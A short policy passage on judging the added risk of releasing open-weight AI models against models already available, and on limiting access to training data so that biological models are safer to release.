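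A reviewer would have to judge how much risk a release adds beyond that of the models people can already download. A model that is weaker than existing open models in every dangerous area adds little risk, even if it could do some harm. The first open model with a dangerous new skill adds a lot, and nobody can undo its release. Reviewers using this comparison would have approved most open models so far, but they would need to repeat it as open models improve, and a series of small increases could still add up to a dangerous model.

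Restricting access to training data could make it safer to release a model's weights. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if the data needed to retrain a biological model for harm were hard to get, developers would have less reason to keep the model closed. This could work for abilities that depend on scarce laboratory results. It would do little to stop a general-purpose model from helping people break into computers, because the code and manuals it would learn from are already widely available online.
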